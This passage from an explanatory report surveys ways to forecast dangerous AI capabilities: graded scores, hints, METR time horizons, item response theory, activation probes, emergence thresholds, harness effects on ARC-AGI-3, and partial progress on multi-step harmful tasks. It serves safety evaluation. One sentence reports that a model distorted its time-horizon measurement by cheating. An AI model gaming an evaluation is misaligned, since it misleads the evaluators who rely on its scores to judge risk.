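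A task with many valid solutions needs a similar sum over solutions. Agent transcripts pose a further problem because the model didn't write all of the text. If 900 of 1,000 tokens are replies from the computer, the average log-likelihood mostly measures how well the model predicts those replies. Scoring only the agent's commands avoids this, but those commands still follow a single recorded route.

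### Outcomes that are already graded

Some tasks produce a numerical score without needing a partial-credit rule. Anthropic gives its models training code and measures how much faster they can make it run. The speed-up was about 3 times in May 2025 and 52 times in April 2026, so it doubled roughly every 2.7 months. A pass/fail test would have missed this growth if its pass mark had been 2 times, which both results exceed, or 100 times, which neither reaches.

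METR's tests of Opus 5.5 included a task scored by speed, a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. The evaluator needs only the starting program, a check that the new version still works, and a timer. But equal gains in speed aren't equally hard to achieve. One clever change might make the program five times faster, and the hardware might then prevent further gains. Few dangerous tasks have an outcome that can be measured on a scale like this. For example, an attacker trying to steal a protected file either gets it or doesn't.

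When the outcome is all-or-nothing, evaluators can measure how much effort success takes. They run the model with several token budgets and find the smallest one at which it succeeds half the time. If one model needs 80 million tokens and its successor needs 20 million, the successor is better, even if both always succeed with 100 million. This doesn't help much before the first success, when the result is only "more than 100 million". Counting the attempts needed for a success has the same limitation and is another way to estimate the success probability by repeated sampling.

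### Making a task easier with hints

If a model always fails a task, evaluators can give it part of the solution and see how much help it needs. *STaD* (2026) defines a model's minimum scaffolding level as the least cumulative help it needs to answer correctly. A level of 0 means it needs no help, and −1 means it fails even with all the help available.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, use hints to forecast success without help. They tried three kinds:

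- **Truncation** shows the model the first part of a reference solution.
- **Masking** shows the whole solution with some of the words hidden.
- **Logit mixing** combines the model's scores for each possible next token with those of a stronger model.

Truncation and masking change only the prompt, so they work with black-box access. Logit mixing requires the scores for every possible token, and this form of it also requires both models to split text into tokens the same way.

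The researchers fit one formula to all the results:

accuracy = max(*F*, *L* + (*A* − *L*) / (1 + exp(−(*aC* + *bH* + *c*))))

*C* is the logarithm of the model's size or training computation, and *H* is the hint level. Accuracy follows an S-shaped curve between *L* and *A*, but never falls below the floor *F*. The constants *a* and *b* determine how much increase in scale has the same effect as a given hint level. If *a* is 2 for each tenfold increase in computation and *b* is 6, a hint level of 0.5 has the same effect as using about 32 times as much computation. To forecast how a larger model will do on the original task, the researchers enter its size and set *H* to zero.

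One test used Delphi, a series of models trained in the same way at different sizes. Logit mixing on models that used at most a thousandth of the target model's computation predicted the target's 25.9% accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) to within 3 percentage points. A forecast from the same smaller models' ordinary scores was 13 points too low. Across all the model families and benchmarks in the main results, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 points without them.

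These forecasts can be fragile. With only one training run at most Delphi sizes, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Truncation and masking each had large errors on Delphi when the target had more than ten times the computation. The errors were in opposite directions, so averaging the two forecasts helped, but the errors might not cancel on another task. The main results also leave out benchmarks on which every model in a family scored zero without hints, so they don't test forecasts for tasks that no available model can do. Van Adrichem and colleagues haven't tried the method on safety evaluations or agents, though they suggest starting an agent partway through a recorded success.

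Hints can also help distinguish between models that rarely succeed. For seven models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME, a mathematics competition, one hinted attempt per problem ranked the models about as accurately as five ordinary attempts. Loss on the reference solutions ranked them less accurately, and on another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, its ranking was slightly worse than chance. Hints might therefore be useful even to an evaluator who has token probabilities.

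The amount of help that best separates models varies. *Graders should cheat* (2025) reports that advanced mathematics and science problems were too hard without hints and too easy with all of them, so one or two hints worked best. It also found that Gemini models made better use of hints than GPT-4o, which was relatively stronger on harder problems. A hinted test can therefore favour a model that uses help well over one that works better alone.

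Accuracy changes less regularly with hints on a single task than on average over a benchmark. In *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025), accuracy on most problems stayed near zero until the hint revealed a critical share of the solution, then rose quickly to nearly 100%. *Hint Tuning* (2026) found that on 68–75% of problems, a model that succeeded with some hints could fail again when it got more. On a dangerous task, a small drop in the help a model needs might therefore be noise, and the model might need a lot of help until shortly before it needs none. Someone also has to write the dangerous solution to cut it into hints.

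### METR's time horizon

Evaluators can instead give a model many different tasks and measure how long a task it can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures length by how long skilled humans take, not by how long the AI runs. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits this curve:

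success probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, β is the steepness of the curve, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero, so the predicted success probability is 50%.

The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve and is much shorter. To find it, set the probability to 80% and solve for *t*:

80% horizon = *h* / 2^(1.39/β)

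With a 50% horizon of 4 hours and β of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 48 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

The 50% horizon has risen quickly:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
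| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first three values come from METR's January 2026 estimates, before a correction in March that lowered some recent results by up to 20%. The uncertainty is large, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% range of 2.7 to 10.4 hours for Opus 4.5. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks, since METR had put GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes on its earlier, smaller set. Poleg's chart of METR's results gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

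METR warns that time horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models can also distort a time horizon by cheating, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

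#### Why the horizon can rise while one task stays at zero

The curve describes an average over tasks, and tasks of the same length can differ greatly. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A dangerous task could be among those a model always fails, perhaps because of one step it can't do, and the model's horizon could still keep rising as it improves on other tasks. Six failures in six attempts are also weak evidence that a model can't do a task, since they are consistent with a success probability of up to 39%.

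METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons in different kinds of work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A longer horizon on these tasks is therefore weak evidence about a model's ability in laboratory biology. The November update reported continued progress on tasks that a computer can check, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

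The horizon can also overstate what a model can do outside the test. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research work, which is messier than a benchmark. METR agrees that its tasks are unusually clean, and has found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. But an attacker may need only a working program, so automatic scores may reflect real ability better for some hacking tasks than for ordinary office work.

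### One scale for models and tasks

METR uses human time to measure how hard a task is. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates difficulty from the results themselves. Its basic formula is:

success probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

θ is the model's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply success rises with ability. The evaluator puts in a table showing which models succeeded on which tasks, and gets an ability for every model and a difficulty for every task. Statisticians call such abilities "latent" because nobody observes them directly. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

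The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies this idea to scores on whole benchmarks. It can keep measuring progress after models have mastered the older benchmarks, because their scores still differ on harder ones. Anyone can calculate an index like this from published scores, without access to the models.

A single ability score can mislead when used to assess one specific hazard. If a developer trains its next model heavily on mathematics, the model's ability score may rise. This would raise its predicted success on every other task, including biology tasks, even if the model is no better at biology.

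If every model fails a task, the results set no upper limit on its difficulty. Suppose *a* is 1 and the best model, with an ability of 2, fails all 20 attempts. Its chance of success is probably below 14%, which would make the difficulty at least 3.8, but it could be 5 or 50. A model with an ability of 4 could then have any chance of success from almost zero to 54%. An evaluator could narrow this range with human completion times, but only by assuming that the task is about as hard for the model as it is for people.

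The assumption that problems hard for people are also hard for models is getting weaker for some models. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared how difficult mathematics problems were for students and for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model. As the model reasoned for longer, the difficulty predicted from its activations became less similar to the difficulty for students. The model also wrote more on problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

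### Reading success from inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can look for signs of success in its activations. They do this with a probe, a small model that they train to make predictions from those activations.

In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (April 2026), Liu, Lun and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from OLMo-3-7B partway through its training and recorded the fraction that were correct. They then trained a probe to predict that fraction from the model's activations on the question alone. They tested the probe on new questions from six benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge.

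AUROC measures a probe's accuracy as the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question that the model answers correctly at least half the time than to one that it doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The best probe, which combined activations from every layer of the model, averaged 0.79. A simple linear probe and a prediction from loss each averaged 0.58.

A probe trained on a version of the model from 200,000 training steps still scored 0.75 on the final version, which had trained for more than 1.4 million steps. Once trained, the probe cut evaluation time from 47 minutes to about 3, so a developer could check a model often during training without waiting for it to write answers.

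However, ranking questions for one model is different from detecting that a new model has improved. In the closest test, Liu and colleagues made the model worse by adding random noise to its weights, and its average score fell from 50% to 29%. The probe's prediction fell only from 52% to 46%, so the probe might similarly underestimate a sudden improvement.

Longer reasoning also makes success harder to predict. In a February 2026 study, Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted, before a model wrote anything, whether it would solve mathematics and coding problems. For GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics, longer reasoning raised accuracy from 87% to 92% but lowered a linear probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. A more complex probe reached 0.76. They didn't test whether a probe trained on mathematics also works on code.

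Some of a probe's success comes from the wording of the question. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) predicted whether step-by-step reasoning would succeed on sets of problems where half the attempts had failed. Probes that read the model's activations before the first word of the answer were right 60% to 76% of the time. A text classifier that saw only the question was right 54% to 69% of the time, so the activations added some information, but not much.

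Training a probe requires examples of success, so if the model has never completed the dangerous task, evaluators would have to train the probe on safer tasks. These studies also don't show that a probe can distinguish a 0.01% chance of success from a 1% chance.

### Choosing a substitute

| Substitute | Access needed | Cost | What it reveals | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturally continuous outcome | Black-box | Low to moderate; a few runs and an automatic check | Steady gains on one task | Few dangerous tasks have one, and equal gains may not be equally hard |
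| Computation or attempts needed | Black-box, with control of the budget | High for long tasks | How much effort success takes | Gives only a lower limit until the first success |
| Graded hints | Black-box for truncation and masking; token scores for logit mixing | Moderate, plus the cost of writing solutions | How close a failing model is to succeeding alone | Extra hints can hurt, and the solution may itself be dangerous |
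| Time horizon | Black-box | High; about 1,000 runs and many paid human attempts | The length of task a model can handle in the tested fields | Averages over tasks, and becomes unreliable near the longest ones |
| Latent ability score | None beyond published scores | Low if the scores exist | General progress across many tests | Can rise without any change in the hazard |
| Internal probe | Weights or activations | High to train, then low for each check | Which questions a model is likely to answer correctly | Needs past successes, and can underestimate large changes |

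## Capability jumps that smooth metrics miss

All of these graded metrics depend on a measured quantity changing gradually before a model starts to succeed. Sometimes that quantity stays flat until then, speeds up after the forecast, or changes because somebody retrained the model or gave it better software.

### Thresholds that remain under continuous metrics

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used models they had trained to test whether jumps disappear under continuous scores. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were each trained on between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They tested saved versions of the models on 12 datasets and plotted the scores against average loss on the training text, called pretraining loss.

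Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores improved steadily from the beginning. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K. On these, every model performed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

Du and colleagues rescored the two exam benchmarks with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. On both measures, models began to beat guessing at about the same loss as they did on accuracy.

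The Brier score also improved before the threshold, but this isn't necessarily an early sign of the capability, because the score can improve without the model learning any answers. Suppose there are four options and each is correct equally often. A model that always gives option A 100% gets an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% gets a better score, 0.75, though it also ignores the question. Before the threshold, the models' Brier scores were never better than 0.75, so the models may only have become less overconfident.

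Du and colleagues make the same objection to the mirage paper's rescoring of LaMDA. By their calculation, only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance on the four tasks shown. They had to guess how the mirage paper scaled its scores, so the objection is plausible but not settled.

Xia and colleagues found that correct answers became steadily more likely on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. Wrong answers became more likely too, and the two probabilities diverged only near the end of training.

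Part of the MMLU threshold could come from the format, since small models struggle to answer with a letter. But models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, so format is probably not the whole explanation. Du and colleagues suspect that the four late tasks are harder. They scored GSM8K only by exact match, so their experiment doesn't show whether a continuous score would have risen earlier.

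Scores began to climb gradually at the threshold, so a developer who kept testing would have had some notice. But Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and these stayed close to chance on all four tasks. A developer with only those models would have had no trend to extrapolate.

If the threshold is known, it can be converted into a model size. Suppose the loss of a model with *N* parameters, trained on a fixed amount of text, is:

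loss = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^α

*L*∞ is the loss that remains however large the model is. If the ability appears when the loss falls below η, the smallest model that has it is:

*N* = *N*₀ / (η − *L*∞)^(1/α)

When α is 0.1, a 10% error in η − *L*∞ changes the predicted size almost threefold. Developers also can't apply the figure of 2.2 to their own models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits it into tokens. Snell and colleagues' finetuning method might locate a threshold that none of the original models has reached.

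### Success that speeds up

A forecast can fail even when the curve is smooth and measurable from the beginning. Hu and colleagues found this on eight BIG-Bench tasks that test whether a model can pick up an unusual pattern from four examples. They applied PassUntil to 20 questions per task.

Their formula predicts a straight line for log(−log *p*), but on five of the eight tasks the curve became steeper as the models grew, which they call "accelerated emergence". On the other three tasks, the shape was unclear because one or two of the smallest models never succeeded.

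Many steps would bend the line the other way, so Hu and colleagues propose that a model contains several circuits (groups of components that carry out a particular computation), any of which can solve the task. If one circuit starts well but improves slowly, and another starts badly but improves fast, the second eventually overtakes the first. The invented example below uses −ln *p* = 8 × *N*^(−0.1) for the first circuit and 40 × *N*^(−0.7) for the second.

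| Model size | Success by the slow circuit | Success by the fast circuit | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.03% | Practically zero | 0.03% |
| 4 units | 0.09% | 0.00003% | 0.09% |
| 16 units | 0.23% | 0.32% | 0.32% |
| 64 units | 0.51% | 11% | 11% |

An evaluator who measured the first two models perfectly and extended the line would forecast a 0.5% success rate for the largest model, which would in fact succeed 11% of the time. The third model's success rate is 0.32%, compared with a forecast of 0.23%, which hints that the forecasts are too low. However, the evaluator would need tens of thousands of attempts to distinguish those two rates.

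The evidence for two circuits is thin. Hu and colleagues showed that a two-circuit formula fits the bent curves better, but it has four constants where the original has two, so it would probably fit better even if there were only one circuit. They didn't look for the circuits inside the models, and they fitted the formula to existing results without using it to predict a larger model's. The bend is better supported than the two-circuit explanation, and it means a forecast of a dangerous capability can be far too low even when every measurement behind it is accurate.

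### Luck in training

Developers usually train one model of each size, and the result depends partly on the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the model's starting weights and the order of its data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the seed.

In one experiment, researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, with some models able to add the longer numbers and others mostly failing. As model size increased, the share of successful runs rose fairly smoothly, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

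This invented example, in which successful runs score 90% and failed runs score zero, shows how the two can differ:

| Model | Share of runs that succeed | Average accuracy | Most common accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| Second | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| Third | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| Largest | 90% | 81% | 90% |

The average rises steadily, but no individual model scores 27% or 54%. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 23% chance of seeing three scores of 0% followed by one of 90%. There is also a 12% chance that the second model succeeds and the third fails, which would make the ability seem to have disappeared.

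Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact-match scoring had created the clusters. For each correct answer, they found the token to which the model gave the lowest probability and took its loss. They then averaged these worst losses over all the test answers:

error = average over answers of (highest loss on any token in the answer)

This score is continuous, because a small change in the token probabilities can only change it a little. It uses the highest loss on any token in the correct answer because mistakes are rare, so an average over all tokens can hide them. Suppose one model gives 39 of the answer's 40 tokens a probability of 99.9% and the last one 1%, while another model gives every token 89%. Both have an average loss of about 0.12. But if each always writes its most likely token, the first gets the answer wrong and the second gets it right. Their highest losses, 4.6 and 0.12, reflect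 this difference.

The two clusters were still there under this score. The models really are different, so a continuous metric doesn't merge the clusters. Averaging over seeds hides that difference whichever metric is used.

Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, randomly reset some of the final layers, and continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's 80 runs split into one cluster near 0% and another at or above 25%, the score from guessing. The larger model consistently scored around 25% or higher. The loss on MMLU also formed separate clusters, while the distribution of loss on the training text had a single peak.

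A score near 0% is worse than guessing, so the model wasn't giving valid multiple-choice answers. The runs therefore differed mainly in whether they had relearned the format, and their scores are weak evidence of differences in knowledge. Resetting the last layers of a trained model also only roughly imitates training from scratch.

Zhao and colleagues' grammar experiment is a cleaner case of models learning different rules. They trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler wrong one. Models with three layers scored around 70% on new sentences where the two rules gave different answers. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. The six-layer models that scored 0% did worse than the three-layer models because they applied the wrong rule consistently.

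Safety evaluators can use the finding that rare successes appeared before most runs succeeded. In the addition experiment, the successful cluster first appeared abruptly, at three layers or at a width of two attention heads (components that let a model use information from earlier tokens). Training many small models could therefore reveal that an ability is within reach while a typical model of that size still fails. This is cheap for toy models but would be far too expensive for the largest ones. Nobody has shown that success on dangerous tasks varies this much between full-scale training runs.

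### Progress that outputs do not show

Some small models improve internally long before their answers change. Researchers call one form of this "grokking". Power and colleagues trained networks on modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. The networks first memorised the training examples and did no better than chance on new ones. After much more training on the same examples, they suddenly began to answer new ones correctly.

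*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) summarises later work that looked inside such networks and found that circuits for the general rule formed gradually while accuracy on new examples stayed flat. Accuracy rose once these circuits were strong enough. A measure of the right circuit would have detected this growth before the test outputs changed. One explanation, which Hu and colleagues take from Varma and colleagues, is that a circuit for memorising competes with one for the general rule, and the general one becomes more efficient during training.

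*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that measurements of loss have also shown improvement before an ability appeared. But this depends on which text the loss is measured on. In Du and colleagues' experiments, overall loss kept falling while the probability of the correct exam answer stayed at chance.

Hong and Hong's experiment shows how hard it is to tell hidden progress from an effect of the metric. They trained a tiny model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random seeds. The loss curves were smooth, but several measures of the generated text changed direction around epochs 230 to 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Over a wider stretch of training, the average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different misspelled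 words peaked and then collapsed.

Hong and Hong interpret this as a phase transition, like water turning to steam. For their main measure, they split the generated text into blocks of 21 words, count the correct words in each, and divide the variance of the counts by their mean. A ratio of 1 suggests rare, random events, and a lower ratio suggests more regular ones. During training, the ratio fell below 1 for correct words and rose towards 1 for misspelled words.

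The flip would happen even without a sudden reorganisation. If each word is correct with probability *q*, independently of the others, the ratio is 1 − *q* for correct words and *q* for misspelled ones. When *q* rises from 10% to 80%, the ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.2 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.8 for misspelled ones. The flip could therefore just reflect the model spelling more words correctly.

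How the model generated text may also have made the change sharper. By default, it wrote the most likely character at each step, so a tiny shift in probability could change the output, just as it can change a multiple-choice grade. The measures describe only the text, so they don't show that anything inside the model changed suddenly.

These small-model results show that a model can change internally while its outputs stay flat, but not that this happens often in large models. Grokking experiments repeat a small dataset many times, while 93.4% of the documents in Du and colleagues' training text never repeated. Du and colleagues suggest that a large model might still master one pattern, such as addition, long before it has finished learning from the rest of its text. To use such internal changes as a warning, an evaluator would have to know which circuit to look for, and researchers have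 mostly identified these circuits in networks that had already learned the task.

### New training, longer reasoning and new harnesses

Developers can also add abilities after pretraining. Berti and colleagues treat reinforcement learning and search over possible answers as a separate source of new abilities in reasoning models. Changing the harness can matter as much, even when the model stays the same.

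Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, can change quickly. The benchmark consists of puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. *Schema* (2026) describes 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that the organisers use for their own tests, and 55 private ones for competitions.

The benchmark already has a graded score. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, each completed level earns points for how few actions the player used compared with a human:

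level score = (human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* then reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same kind of simple harness, and called the result a "noticeable step-function change".

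The rise looks less sudden when measured in odds. If the scores were success rates, the odds of success would have grown about 20-fold from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and 20-fold again to GPT-6 Astra. A forecaster who extended the first step would have predicted 62% for GPT-6 Astra, almost exactly its actual score. The match is partly luck, since it rests on two points and a scale chosen in hindsight, and the scores aren't success rates. Still, it suggests that the move from 0.43% to 7.8% was a bigger warning than its size in percentage points implies. The earlier scores of around half a percent showed no trend to extend.

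Part of the problem was that the score graded how many actions a model took to solve a game. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more actions than people, so that scores would rise as they became more efficient. Instead, the pattern was almost binary, because a model that worked out a game's rules then usually played about as efficiently as a person. Counting actions therefore gave little information about a model's progress towards working out the rules, which was the hard part.

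#### The same model on two harnesses

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result to the official harness. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old messages, used compaction, which summarises a long history. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

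OpenAI has an obvious interest in a harness that raises its scores. But ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra itself, both on its Standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and on a Provider Adapter with features like OpenAI's. It also varied how much the model could reason:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
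| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum more than tripled the model's score on the Standard harness, while effort hardly affected the score on the Provider Adapter. The model scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

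The Next Web also criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. Even that comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from pretraining and how much from later training, because the two models may differ in both.

These ARC-AGI-3 scores show how misleading a low score on one harness can be. Five weeks before ARC Prize published Astra's results, OpenAI showed that an older model could do much better than its official score, and anyone who had tried a harness with better memory could have found this out earlier. The scores don't measure a dangerous capability, though, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

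### Smooth curves from many models

There is good evidence that many abilities improve gradually. Du and colleagues found that scores rose steadily on eight of their twelve datasets, and that most of the published results they examined for Meta's LLaMA models followed a single upward trend. Plots that pool many models, such as all those on a public leaderboard, may also show smooth curves, but pooling can hide a jump that occurs in every model family.

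Suppose ten model families each jump from 0% to 80% on a task, with one family jumping at each step up in size. The average then rises by 8 points per step, so its graph looks gradual even though every developer saw a sudden change. Families will jump at different sizes if they use different training data, and finetuned versions may jump earlier still.

The choice of horizontal axis can also hide a jump. Du and colleagues' models followed a single curve when scores were plotted against loss, but not when plotted against training computation. Pooling the models in one plot would therefore spread the threshold at a loss of 2.2 over a wide range of computation.

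Averaging over questions can also hide changes. As models grow, their scores may fall and then rise on questions of one difficulty, while rising and then falling on questions of another. Berti and colleagues describe how these patterns can cancel out, so that progress seems to stall. Evaluators can avoid both problems by plotting each model family separately and publishing results for individual questions. A smooth pooled curve is useful for forecasting the field's average, but a developer can't rely on it much to predict how its own next model will perform.

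### What a better metric could cure

A finer metric works best when the probability of success was already rising and the test was too coarse to show it. Evaluators can also use it to detect whether improvement is accelerating, if they have accurate results from at least three model sizes. They can't use it to detect a faster circuit that hasn't yet affected the model's answers.

Two continuous metrics gave no reliable warning at Du and colleagues' threshold, so changing the experiment is more promising there than changing the score. Researchers could, for example, finetune the models or ask the questions in another format. When results vary between training runs, researchers need to measure the share of runs that succeed, which requires more runs. Internal measures might catch hidden progress, but only if researchers already know what to look for.

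No metric applied to an old model can predict the effect of a training method or harness that developers haven't invented yet. Evaluators can try the best harnesses available and leave a margin for better ones, but they have to test again whenever the model's training, reasoning budget or tools change.

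## Whether partial progress toward harm signals real risk

Even an accurate graded score may not show how dangerous a model is. If a harmful task has five steps and a model can do four of them, the model can't cause the harm alone, but it might help someone who can do the fifth.

### Bottlenecks and substitutes

One view is that causing harm requires completing every step, so a score that gives credit for the easy ones overstates the danger. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, use this argument to exclude most people with no technical training from a study led by Amazon. They write that such a person faces "compounding barriers" at every stage of an attack, which make success implausible even with a very capable model. Wei defends all-or-nothing scoring with a similar argument.

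The opposing view is that people supply the steps a model misses, so a model that does most of them already poses a risk. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls for testing people and models together for this reason. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) argues that someone who gets further through a procedure may be more likely to finish it eventually, so help with the early steps could matter even if nobody finishes during a study.

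Whether partial progress signals real risk can depend on who is using the model. Gupta and colleagues think a model adds little risk in the hands of an untrained person, but under their rule, a large enough improvement at a single stage can count as "material uplift" for people with some training. Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of achieving something, compared with the other means available.

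### Five steps, with one missing

Suppose a task has five equally weighted steps. A model completes each of the first four 90% of the time if the earlier steps are done, but never completes the fifth.

average credit = (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0) / 5 = 72%

success alone = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0 = 0%

success if a person always supplies the fifth step = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 66%

The same 72% describes a model that can't do any harm alone and one that gives the right partner a two-in-three chance.

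Changes in the score can be just as misleading. If the next model does the first four steps perfectly, average credit rises from 72% to 80%, but its chance of completing all five steps alone is still zero. If it instead completes the fifth step 10% of the time, average credit rises only to 74%, but its chance of completing the task alone rises from zero to 6.6%. Only the first improvement helps someone who can already do the fifth step, raising their chance of success with the model from 66% to 100%.

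### Choosing between the average, the weakest step and the product

The right summary depends on who is acting and what they can do without the model.

Multiplying the steps' pass rates gives the chance that a model acting alone completes every step in one try, if each rate assumes the earlier steps succeeded. For a person working with a model, evaluators should multiply the pair's pass rates, using the person's rate for any step the person does.

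**The weakest step** matters most when an attacker can retry each step and keep earlier progress. A step with pass rate *q* takes 1/*q* tries on average. If the fifth step in the example had a 1% pass rate, the whole task would take about 104 tries on average, 100 of them on that step. Making the other four steps perfect would reduce the average by less than half a try. The lowest pass rate is also the exact chance of success in a single run if any run that could pass the hardest step would also pass the others.

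Average credit across steps is the right measure for someone who could do the whole task without the model and wants to save work. If each of five steps takes an expert ten hours, the model does 36 of the 50 hours' work on average, or 72%, before subtracting the time the expert spends checking the model's work. When some steps take longer, evaluators should weight them by time.

The average can also be read as a success rate among less capable people. Suppose each potential attacker can do every step except one, which is equally likely to be any of the five. The model completes the missing step 90% of the time for four-fifths of them and never for the rest, so 72% succeed. The table extends this to people who lack more steps, again chosen at random, and compares the model with one that completes each step 72% of the time.

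| Steps the person can't do | Success with a model at 90% on four steps and 0% on one | Success with a model at 72% on all five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% |
| 2 | 49% | 52% |
| 3 | 29% | 37% |
| 4 | 13% | 27% |
| 5 | 0% | 19% |

Both models have the same average credit, and they are equally useful to someone who can't do one randomly chosen step. The weak step matters more for people who can do fewer of the steps themselves.

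Real gaps in ability follow patterns rather than falling at random. If people and models both struggle with hands-on work, for example, the model will be weakest where people most need help, and average partial credit will overstate the danger. If people are good at the steps where models do poorly, average credit may understate it.

### Who can supply the missing step

*A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a harmless example of substitution, a protein production project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. People chose the goal and set the limits, GPT-5 designed the details of more than 36,000 experiments, and an automated laboratory carried them out. Together they made the protein at a cost 40% below the previous record. GPT-5 couldn't have done the physical steps, so it would have scored zero on the full task if tested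 alone.

It is hard to say how much of the gain came from GPT-5. The biggest improvement came when the team gave the model internet access and analysis tools, but they improved two of the ingredients at the same time. The team also had expert staff and a robotic laboratory, which few attackers would have.

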